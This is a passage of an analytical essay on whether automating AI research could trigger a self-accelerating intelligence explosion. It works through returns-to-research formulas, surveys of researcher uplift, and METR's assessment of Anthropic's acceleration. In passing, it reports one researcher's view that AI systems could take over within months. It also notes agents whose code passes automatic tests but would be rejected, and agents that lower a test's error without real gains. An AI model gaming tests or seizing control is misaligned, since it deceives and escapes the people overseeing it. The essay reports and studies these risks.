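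The first row needs some explanation. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. If one team had all the chips instead of a fifth of them, it might work only 1.5 times as fast. If its code were also written instantly, it could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished and work almost five times as fast.

The estimates multiply to 5.8, with a range from 3.4 to 10, and Kokotajlo and Lifland round this down to 5. They say openly that these are guesses. The rows may also overlap, since a smaller experiment has less compute to waste. An estimate of 5 is close to the maximum that Greenblatt's formula gives when software is 95 per cent of the work. When software is 60 per cent, the maximum is 1.7, so the estimate of 5 depends on engineers being able to relieve the shortage of chips as well as save researchers'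 time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a "superhuman AI researcher", which also chooses experiments as well as the best person does, would make research go 25 times as fast. They began with a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60 per cent of their speed with a tenth of the compute. They lowered this to 40 per cent for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on compute. On that basis, speeding everyone up 30 times with the same chips would make progress about 7 times as fast, and having 30 times as many workers would triple that.

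They add another factor of 2.5 for raising every researcher to the standard of the best, based on the answers of eight acquaintances who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company in which everyone matched its best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as one in which everyone was average. After they deduct for the copies' lack of variety, the total is 26. A separate calculation gives 24, using answers from five current or former employees of leading companies.

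The two results agree closely, but both use the same factor of 2.5, and all the surveys were small and informal. The method that produced the multiplier of 5 for the coder gave 417 when Kokotajlo and Lifland applied it to the researcher. They rejected 417 as too high and accept that this is a reason to suspect the 5 is too high as well. All these multipliers apply only to software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent AI progress to growing compute, so making software progress five times faster would make overall progress closer to two or three times faster.

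The difference between 5 and 25 comes from judgement as well as the speed and number of workers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland don't assume that a coding system will have it. They give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, which is roughly the chance they give the strong claim. Otherwise, they expect that people without AI help would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. They give a 30 per cent chance that this step is a scientific problem that more engineering would not solve.

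The AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. This is a large part of why its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had.

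## Whether faster research feeds on itself

Automating the software work would give a company's research a one-time speedup. An intelligence explosion requires research to keep getting faster. The argument that this would happen doesn't depend on AI systems having deep ideas. Routine improvements could be enough, because some of them make the next improvement faster to find.

If, for example, agents make a company's experiments and its AI workers 5 per cent more efficient, the same chips can run 5 per cent more of both. Progress then accelerates only if the next improvement of this size takes less than 5 per cent more work to find than the last one.

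### Three loops

AI research can feed on itself most directly by making code more efficient. A company uses chips both for experiments and for the agents that do research, so code that needs half the computation lets the same chips run twice as many of each. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated that the efficiency of training and running language models was doubling about every six months. They also estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, so each doubling adds a great many agents.

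The gains from this loop run out first in the work that agents find easiest. The economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that there is a natural limit to how much kernels can be improved. Once these easy gains are gone, the loop increasingly depends on changes to the models themselves, which take experiments to test.

In a second loop, agents could make each experiment more informative by wasting fewer runs and learning more from small models. As Eth and Davidson note, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

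But removing waste helps only once. For the loop to continue, it would have to produce AI systems that are better at choosing and interpreting experiments, the tasks that the agents on the two NeurIPS questions did worst at. Some improvements also show up only in large runs, no matter how well researchers design the small ones.

Better harnesses form a third loop, in which the same model does better work. Ord lists this among the ways AI could improve AI. It is probably the fastest loop, because an agent can rewrite and test a harness within a day, while training a new base model can take months. The gains can also be large. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements to how people use or fine-tune a finished model often raised performance on particular kinds of task as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about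 a hundred times.

But a harness mostly helps a model use abilities it already has. GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from removing a handicap and can't be repeated. The next model may also make an old harness unnecessary. For example, software that forces agents to change one thing at a time doesn't help an agent that already does so.

The loops can still reinforce one another. Doubling the speed of the code, the information from each experiment and the work each agent does could together produce up to an eightfold gain. A new model may also give harness builders new abilities to work with. So the limits of any one loop don't determine whether the whole process accelerates. That depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find compared with how quickly the research workforce grows.

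### The threshold

Eth and Davidson express this comparison as the *returns to research*, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research (all the work done so far) doubles. If researchers have put in 10,000 years of work, doubling cumulative research takes another 10,000. If *r* is 2, efficiency would double twice over that period, making it four times as high.

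Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that their number grows in proportion to software efficiency, and that nothing else is scarce. We can then work out in three steps how long each doubling of software efficiency takes.

1. To double efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
2. After each doubling of efficiency, the company can run twice as many AI workers on the same chips.
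3. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long.

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

An *r* of 1.2 soon produces far more progress than an *r* of 0.8. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. If *r* is 1.2, efficiency doubles about nine times in six months, and the formula predicts infinite efficiency after a little over nine months. That can't happen, so something the formula leaves out would have to slow progress first. If *r* is 0.8, efficiency doubles nearly seven times in the first year and only three times in the second. But the first year's gain is still more than a hundredfold, so AI could be transformed within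 a year even if progress is slowing.

The formula depends on several assumptions, some of which favour an explosion more than others:

- AI systems do all the research, including the parts that need judgement.
- Finished models become cheaper to run, not just cheaper to train. Otherwise the number of workers wouldn't grow.
- The workers become more numerous but no smarter. If they also became smarter, progress would be faster than the formula predicts.
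- Twice as many workers do twice as much useful research. If they duplicate one another's work, progress speeds up or slows down more gradually. The threshold stays at 1 if the estimate of *r* comes from past growth, which already includes such duplication.
- *r* stays constant. In reality it has to fall eventually, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do.
- The company never has to wait for experiments, training runs or new data.

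### What fixed chips do to the threshold

AI workers also need chips for their experiments. Greenblatt's formula uses assumed exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, so if the number of experiments stays fixed, twice as many workers make research only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8.

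If Davidson is right that better algorithms let the same chips run more useful experiments, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of experiments. Research then speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2, so the threshold returns to 1.

If sceptics are right that only near-frontier experiments are useful, the number of useful experiments doesn't grow, and the threshold stays at 1.8. An intermediate case is also possible. If the size of a useful experiment has to grow only with the square root of frontier models' effective compute, the threshold is about 1.3.

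The table shows how long each doubling would take compared with the last. Numbers below 1 mean that progress accelerates.

| *r* | Useful experiments can stay the same size | They grow with the square root of the frontier | They grow as fast as the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.39 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.37 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

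In all these cases, research speed is proportional to efficiency raised to a power *x*, and progress accelerates when *r* times *x* is greater than 1. The power *x* is 1 in the first column, 0.775 in the second and 0.55 in the third.

Work that still needs people lowers *x* further. Suppose software is 60 per cent of researchers' work, AI systems do all of it, and the researchers can easily shift towards methods that use more code. With a fixed number of experiments, *x* is then 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, and *r* would have to exceed 3. If software is 95 per cent of the work, *r* has to exceed only 1.9, hardly more than under full automation. If people can't shift their work, the time it takes them limits the pace of research, and no value of *r* can keep it accelerating. An explosion is therefore unlikely if only the weak claim is true, but the middle claim would make one almost as likely as the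 strong claim would.

### Ball's laboratory

Ball's imaginary laboratory has 800 staff looking for gains within current methods and 200 exploring new methods. For the 800, he starts from Dario Amodei's estimate that each laboratory quadruples its efficiency every year. In Hyperdimensional, Ball writes this as a gain of 400 per cent and considers how automated engineers might change it. Efficiency gains multiply, so his figures look different when converted into doublings.

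| Outcome for the 800 | Efficiency after a year | Doublings in the year | Pace compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human research today | 4 times | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Yearly gain rises by a fifth | 4.8 times | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Yearly gain doubles | 8 times | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Yearly gain rises tenfold | 40 times | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Ball calls the tenfold outcome extreme and unlikely. In it, ten times as many researchers achieve ten times the yearly gain, but the doublings come only 2.7 times as fast, less than the 3.5 times Greenblatt's formula gives for ten times the labour.

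In Ball's most pessimistic outcome, automated researchers find only the improvements that people would have found anyway, but much sooner. If they found four years' worth of improvements in one year, efficiency would rise 256-fold that year, far more than in his extreme case. This outcome is pessimistic only if so few improvements remain that the researchers would soon run out.

These yearly figures don't show whether the gain would feed on itself. Suppose the laboratory starts at the extreme pace of 5.3 doublings a year, AI does all the research from then on, and the pace depends only on *r*. If *r* is 0.8, the laboratory gets about four doublings in the first year, 2.3 in the second and 1.7 in the third. By then it would be progressing more slowly than people do today. If *r* is 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than two years.

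The 200 explorers could change *r* itself. A new kind of model might make many easy improvements possible, as the transformer did, for the 800 to work through. Ball thinks the effect would depend on how good the explorers' ideas are, how many new directions remain, and how many of those need data from the physical world. Robots, for instance, might need recordings of human perception that no automated researcher can produce. He still expects some gain. But if the 800's work is automated and good new ideas remain rare, research could speed up sharply and then slow as current methods reach their limits.

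### Estimates of returns to research

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency grows by 20 per cent a year and research effort by 10 per cent, *r* is about 2. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
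| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the image-recognition figure the most weight, although its plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. They add that a preliminary analysis by Epoch suggested a value at least as high for language models. They then raise their estimate because it leaves out both improvements that multiply with better training, such as harnesses, and entirely new abilities. They think each could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Their best guess for *r* is about 1 to 4.

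The evidence for such a high range is not strong. The image-recognition estimate counts only researchers as the research input, although the quality of their work may have changed and their chips improved enormously. It also measures how efficiently models train, but the number of AI workers depends on how efficiently models run. The two factors of two are judgements. The estimate for algorithms in general is weaker still. It divides the typical annual growth in efficiency, 28 per cent, by the growth in American programming jobs and computing degrees, about 7 per cent. Nearly half the kinds of algorithm in the data hardly improved, so a slightly different sample could give a much lower typical figure.

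Eth and Davidson note that each larger generation of computers let researchers try methods that nobody had been able to test at that scale, and that researchers may have picked the easiest improvements each time. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would not get new easy improvements this way. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their range to about 0.5 to 2, with the lower values more likely if progress requires large experiments.

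Comparing this lower range with a threshold of 1.8 would count the shortage of chips twice. We can either keep the original range of 1 to 4 and raise the threshold to 1.8, or multiply the range by 0.55 and keep the threshold at 1. Multiplying gives 0.55 to 2.2, very close to Eth and Davidson's own lower range. In both cases, the threshold falls inside the range, so we can't tell from these estimates whether there would be an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson conclude that one is "at least decently likely", assuming society doesn't prevent it, and that nobody can be confident either way.

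### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's loop, in which people still do much of the work, could already sustain an acceleration. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Each doubling of the compute behind a model has added about 4.5 points to its score, and they assume that a doubling of software efficiency adds the same.

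The calculation assumes that the returns to research, *r*, are 1, because both software efficiency and the inputs to research seem to have roughly tripled each year. For faster research to feed on itself, each doubling of efficiency must then also double research output. A gain of 4.5 points would therefore have to double a company's research output, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

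To estimate the actual effect, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no help at the start of this period, and for the end they used an estimate by Anthropic staff that a recent model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point. In the earlier rule, this makes *x* about 0.56, so if *r* is 1, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

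Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Researcher uplift also overstates the gain for the whole company. But their 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect has been growing. A model that can finish a task may help far more than one that can do half of it, even if their scores differ by only a few points.

The result also depends heavily on the returns to research. The paper lists estimates of yearly progress in algorithms that range from 1.5 times for small models to 10 times for the whole process of building a model. If efficiency grew tenfold each year and everything else stayed the same, *r* would be about 2.1, the required effect would fall to roughly 7 per cent per point, and the loop would already be strong enough. If efficiency grew 2.5 times a year, which is one estimate for the basic training of frontier models,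 the required effect would be about 18 per cent per point. We can't tell which side of the threshold the loop is on without a much better measurement of algorithmic progress.

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, was more sceptical in September 2026. He thinks the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts *r* times *x* in the rule above between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham's calculation gives a similar result with lower estimates of how much AI helps researchers. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures instead of 4, the loop would need to be 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger.

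Naam also doubts that AI systems are close to working without people. In OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, agents working without human help finished 86 per cent of the shortest tasks, which would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that agents succeed alone 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, and the figure for July was similar to the figure for the whole period from January. Based on Epoch's index, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach that success rate on four-hour tasks, which are 16 times as long.

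Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may give better agents harder or vaguer ones, so the agents could be improving while their success rate stayed flat. A researcher who steps in for five minutes may also save a whole day's work. Naam's figures are good evidence against full automation in mid-2026, but they are less informative about how much agents speed up research when people help them.

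### Losses along the way

An AI system that improves itself might lose some of the gain at each step. Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that an explosion requires three things: models must keep improving themselves, each improvement must make the next one bigger, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects AI to become central to building AI, but thinks friction will keep all three conditions from being met. He predicts that companies will see more repeated work and more loss as they add agents and compute.

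His main example is that agents are good at lowering a model's error on a fixed test, but users may not find the resulting model any more useful. He says the best researchers make many improvements work together. In post-training, he thinks over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last few per cent of performance, especially in achieving it without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent that finds a hundred separate improvements may therefore leave most of the work undone.

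The Athanor campaign is evidence against this, since its agents improved a model on six kinds of task at once. But they relied on data from stronger models, and nobody tested whether the new model was any better at AI research, as it would have to be for the research to feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate on their own if they are easier to practise and check.

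Lambert also quotes an older argument by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that intelligence gets harder to understand the more we learn about it. As evidence, Allen cites the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. We can learn little about AI from this, because patents are a poor measure of discovery and the formula for *r* already assumes that improvements get harder to find.

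Lambert expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve, but the shape depends on what we measure. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a player's strength. A program that gains the same number of rating points every year improves linearly in its rating and exponentially in its odds of winning. Epoch's index is similar because steady doublings of computing power add a steady number of points. Lambert's straight line and someone else's exponential could therefore describe the same progress, although neither would be an explosion.

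### How long each turn takes

The formula for *r* treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately put more agents to work. In practice, the company has to finish and test an improvement, and often train a new model, before benefiting from it. Ord calls this delay the *generation time*, and shows that the curve can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero.

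Suppose each turn of the feedback loop takes a month, and ability grows each month by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is finite after any number of months. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity after one month. Ord therefore considers the normal case for an explosion, if one happens, to be growth that is faster than exponential but always finite.

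Eth and Davidson argue that training time would delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its training runs a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. It could repeat this with later gains, so runs would keep getting shorter. Ord expects them to reach some minimum length. But even if that minimum were a week, a company could train fifty generations of models in a year.

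The size of the training run can also limit progress, and shorter runs don't solve that. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to use them. In their equation, ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is 100 and algorithm quality rises from 50 to 100, ability doubles. Improving the algorithms further adds nothing until the company gets more chips. The real limit is probably less strict, but any similar limit would make the existing estimates of *r* too high for a company with a fixed number of chips.

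### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Published | What AI does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | March 2025 | All the research | *r* of 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed chips |
| Ball | February 2026 | Much of the software work | Yearly gain of 4.8 to 40 times, or the same gains sooner |
| Lambert | March 2026 | Many narrow tasks | Fast progress but no explosion |
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2026 | What it does now | Effect of 9 per cent per point, with 15 needed |
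| Naam | September 2026 | What it does now | Loop 5 to 10 times too weak |

Some of these results disagree less than they seem to. Eth and Davidson describe a company in which AI does all the research, while Cunningham and Naam describe today's loop, in which people do much of it. The loop could be too weak now but strong enough after full automation, because agents would no longer have to wait for people.

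Their estimates of the returns to research conflict, however. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range. In Greenblatt's formula, with *r* at 1 and a fixed number of experiments, even full automation wouldn't produce an explosion unless AI workers also became smarter. With *r* at 2, it would, though each doubling would take only 3 per cent less time than the last. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also traces the disagreement to how quickly new algorithms get harder to find and how much finding them depends on compute. No one has yet measured either well enough to settle the argument.

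All five sources predate METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. Cunningham's paper was circulating by July, when two of its economists summarised it in a note for METR (2026). If we replace the 4-fold gain in Cunningham's calculation with the staff's estimate of 12-fold from the November report, and keep the 16 points, the loop comes out almost exactly at the threshold. But METR gave that estimate little weight. The staff were also judging a newer model, which presumably scores higher, so the effect per point would be smaller.

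The report still changed some forecasts, but others remain doubtful. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project now expects rapid progress sooner, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a more doubtful analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further gain has required more resources, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since ideas also get harder to find in Eth and Davidson's explosive case.

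## What has been measured inside AI companies

Whether today's feedback loop can sustain itself depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up research, which outsiders can learn only from records that the companies keep. The amount of code written is the easiest measure to collect, but it is the least direct measure of progress. Staff estimates of their own productivity and estimates of how much of the research AI leads cover more of the job. The most direct of these measures is how fast new models' test scores rise.

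### Counting code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (added to its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That share doesn't measure how much work AI saves. If an engineer writes her usual 20 lines and Claude adds 80 that nobody would otherwise have written, Claude's share is 80 per cent, but the engineer is no faster.

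In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as it had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa used this increase to estimate researcher uplift, assuming that code is still as good and concise as it was before 2025. Every standard economic model he considered gave an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone.

To see roughly why, suppose researchers spend the same share of their time on code as before but produce eight times as much in that time. If they can easily shift their work towards methods that use more code, their overall uplift is 8 raised to the power of that share. The uplift is 2 if coding takes a third of their time and 3.5 if it takes 60 per cent.

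Kwa says that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. The assumption about quality is the obvious weak point. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' fixes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. Anthropic counts only code that it accepted, which should exclude the worst code, but accepted code can still be longer than necessary. If Claude's programs are twice as long as a person's would be, the eightfold increase is really fourfold, and the uplift of 3.5 falls to 2.3.

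### Asking the staff

Staff can estimate how AI affects their whole job, including the parts that don't involve code. Estimates by Anthropic's staff have risen rapidly. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong who suspected the figures were inflated. Staff later reported an uplift of 4 with Mythos Preview. In October 2026 they estimated an uplift of about 12, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

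People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, even just after doing it. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes an experiment that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each listed real tasks that needed doing, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

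Tasks took the programmers 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

The slowdown itself is weak evidence about 2026, because the models have improved a great deal and these programmers knew their own code unusually well. By February 2026, METR (2026) had newer data on programmers' speed with and without AI, but many programmers in the follow-up had left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the new results likely understate its benefit.

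The programmers' error in estimating their speed is more relevant to Anthropic. They overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimate would fall from 12 to 8, which is still very large. But we have no reason to think the factor would be the same when people compare their current work with how they worked without AI a year or more ago.

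The answer also depends on how people interpret the question. The technical workers who told METR (2026) that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable also reported a median threefold increase in speed. Both answers could be right, since AI makes it worth doing many small jobs that people would otherwise have skipped. Looking back, the same workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, around the time it was slowing down the programmers in METR's experiment. The two groups did different work, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about self-reported estimates.

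Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the earlier figure of 4 more strictly. Under that interpretation, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who, without any AI help, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the piece, considered that very unlikely. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

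### Research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed a measure that doesn't depend on staff judging their own productivity. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. It also measures how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its compute. It reports that Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, with people still supervising.

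This measure is closer to the question of whether AI is doing research or only carrying out researchers' instructions. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude's share of the work doesn't measure its share of the progress. If Claude led 26 per cent of projects and all of them were routine, it might have contributed much less than 26 per cent of the improvement in the next model. Research could also have sped up without Claude replacing anyone, if those projects included work that people had never had time for.

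thezvi, a newsletter on AI, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures. He got Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining 74 per cent will be about as easy to automate as the first 26, whereas a company would normally hand over the easiest work first.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

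The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, the history of the company's algorithmic efficiency and training compute, internal surveys and counts of merged code, and they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

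METR's main finding is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published lower estimates of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku estimate because it includes newer, unreleased models.

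The confidence interval covers noise in the scores but not uncertainty about what the scores mean. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This judgement applies only to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress may not have sped up as much on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade.

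METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, if progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and contributes little on its own, though METR saw signs that independent contributions will soon matter more. So if AI caused the acceleration, it did so mostly by making researchers faster, which doesn't show that AI can do the research without them.

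METR also says it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. It might instead have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, since ordinary progress afterwards would then look fast.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than it should. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence, and much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations.

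Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the grounds that revealing what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

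### A late catch-up, or one large jump

A doubled growth rate does not itself show what caused the doubling. After METR's report, the writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments started that year and still being added to, that OpenAI's models had shown a similar speedup. Their scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Hardly anyone attributed the speedup to coding agents, which were not yet good enough to cause it. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025.

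Each company has therefore sped up once, by roughly the same factor, and the industry has not sped up twice. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. METR believes AI has since become the main cause, but Anthropic redacted its reasons. OpenAI's faster growth also lasted, so Anthropic's continued growth at the faster rate doesn't rule out a catch-up. A second increase in Anthropic's growth rate would be harder to explain that way.

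The scores may also reflect a sudden jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no faster growth afterwards. The difference matters because a jump from moving to a larger kind of model happens once, while faster growth keeps adding to progress. The chart has so few models that small choices about which ones to include can change whether much of the acceleration is attributed to the jump or to faster growth.

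### What OpenAI and Google have recorded

OpenAI and Google have released data on how their own staff use AI, measuring success on real work instead of benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these data show agents succeeding on much shorter tasks than METR's time horizons suggest. He reports that the length of task on which OpenAI's agents succeed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart had predicted.

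These findings could be compatible with METR's assessment, since it covers only well-specified tasks and Naam's figures come from messier real work. But the two sources also cover different companies. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released comparably detailed records. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the companies and how much from the tasks.

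### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. Models improve because of larger training runs as well as better software. Training compute did not start growing faster, so software has to account for the whole acceleration. Cotra thinks software progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
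2. Software progress depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need ever more help to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra suggests an uplift of perhaps 10.

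The range of 2.5 to 3 depends on how much of the earlier progress came from software. Suppose software and training compute each used to add one unit of progress per year, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while compute still adds one, software has to add three, which is three times as much as before. If software used to provide two-thirds of the progress, it would need to go only 2.5 times as fast.

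The third step is the least precise. Suppose software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast, and the extra progress so far has made the next improvement 25 per cent harder to find (an invented figure). Research effort then has to be 2.5 × 1.25, or about 3.1, times what it was. Squaring this gives an uplift of 9.8. If improvements had become 50 per cent harder to find, the uplift would be 14.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. She doubts that Anthropic could have got the same speedup by hiring more people, no matter how many.

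Small errors in the measured acceleration become large errors in the uplift. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to the range of METR's estimates, assuming that software used to provide half of all progress. It does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall progress compared with before | Software progress | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
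| 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 4.0 |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 |
| 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 21 |
| 3.0 times | 5.0 times | 25 |

Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. Conversely, Greenblatt's formula implies that an uplift of 12 makes software progress 3.9 times as fast. If half of overall progress comes from growth in training compute, and that growth hasn't sped up, overall progress is about 2.5 times as fast, and somewhat less once ideas become harder to find. The staff's estimate is therefore more plausible than it seems when compared with the measured acceleration of 1.9. But the agreement between the two estimates adds only a little support to either, because one comes from a casual poll and the other from a calculation that could have given 3 or 25.

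Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR reported seeing no significant limits on further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. But compounding requires the growth rate to keep rising, and Anthropic's published scores so far are consistent with a single switch to a faster, steady rate.

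### Whether extra research compute did half the work

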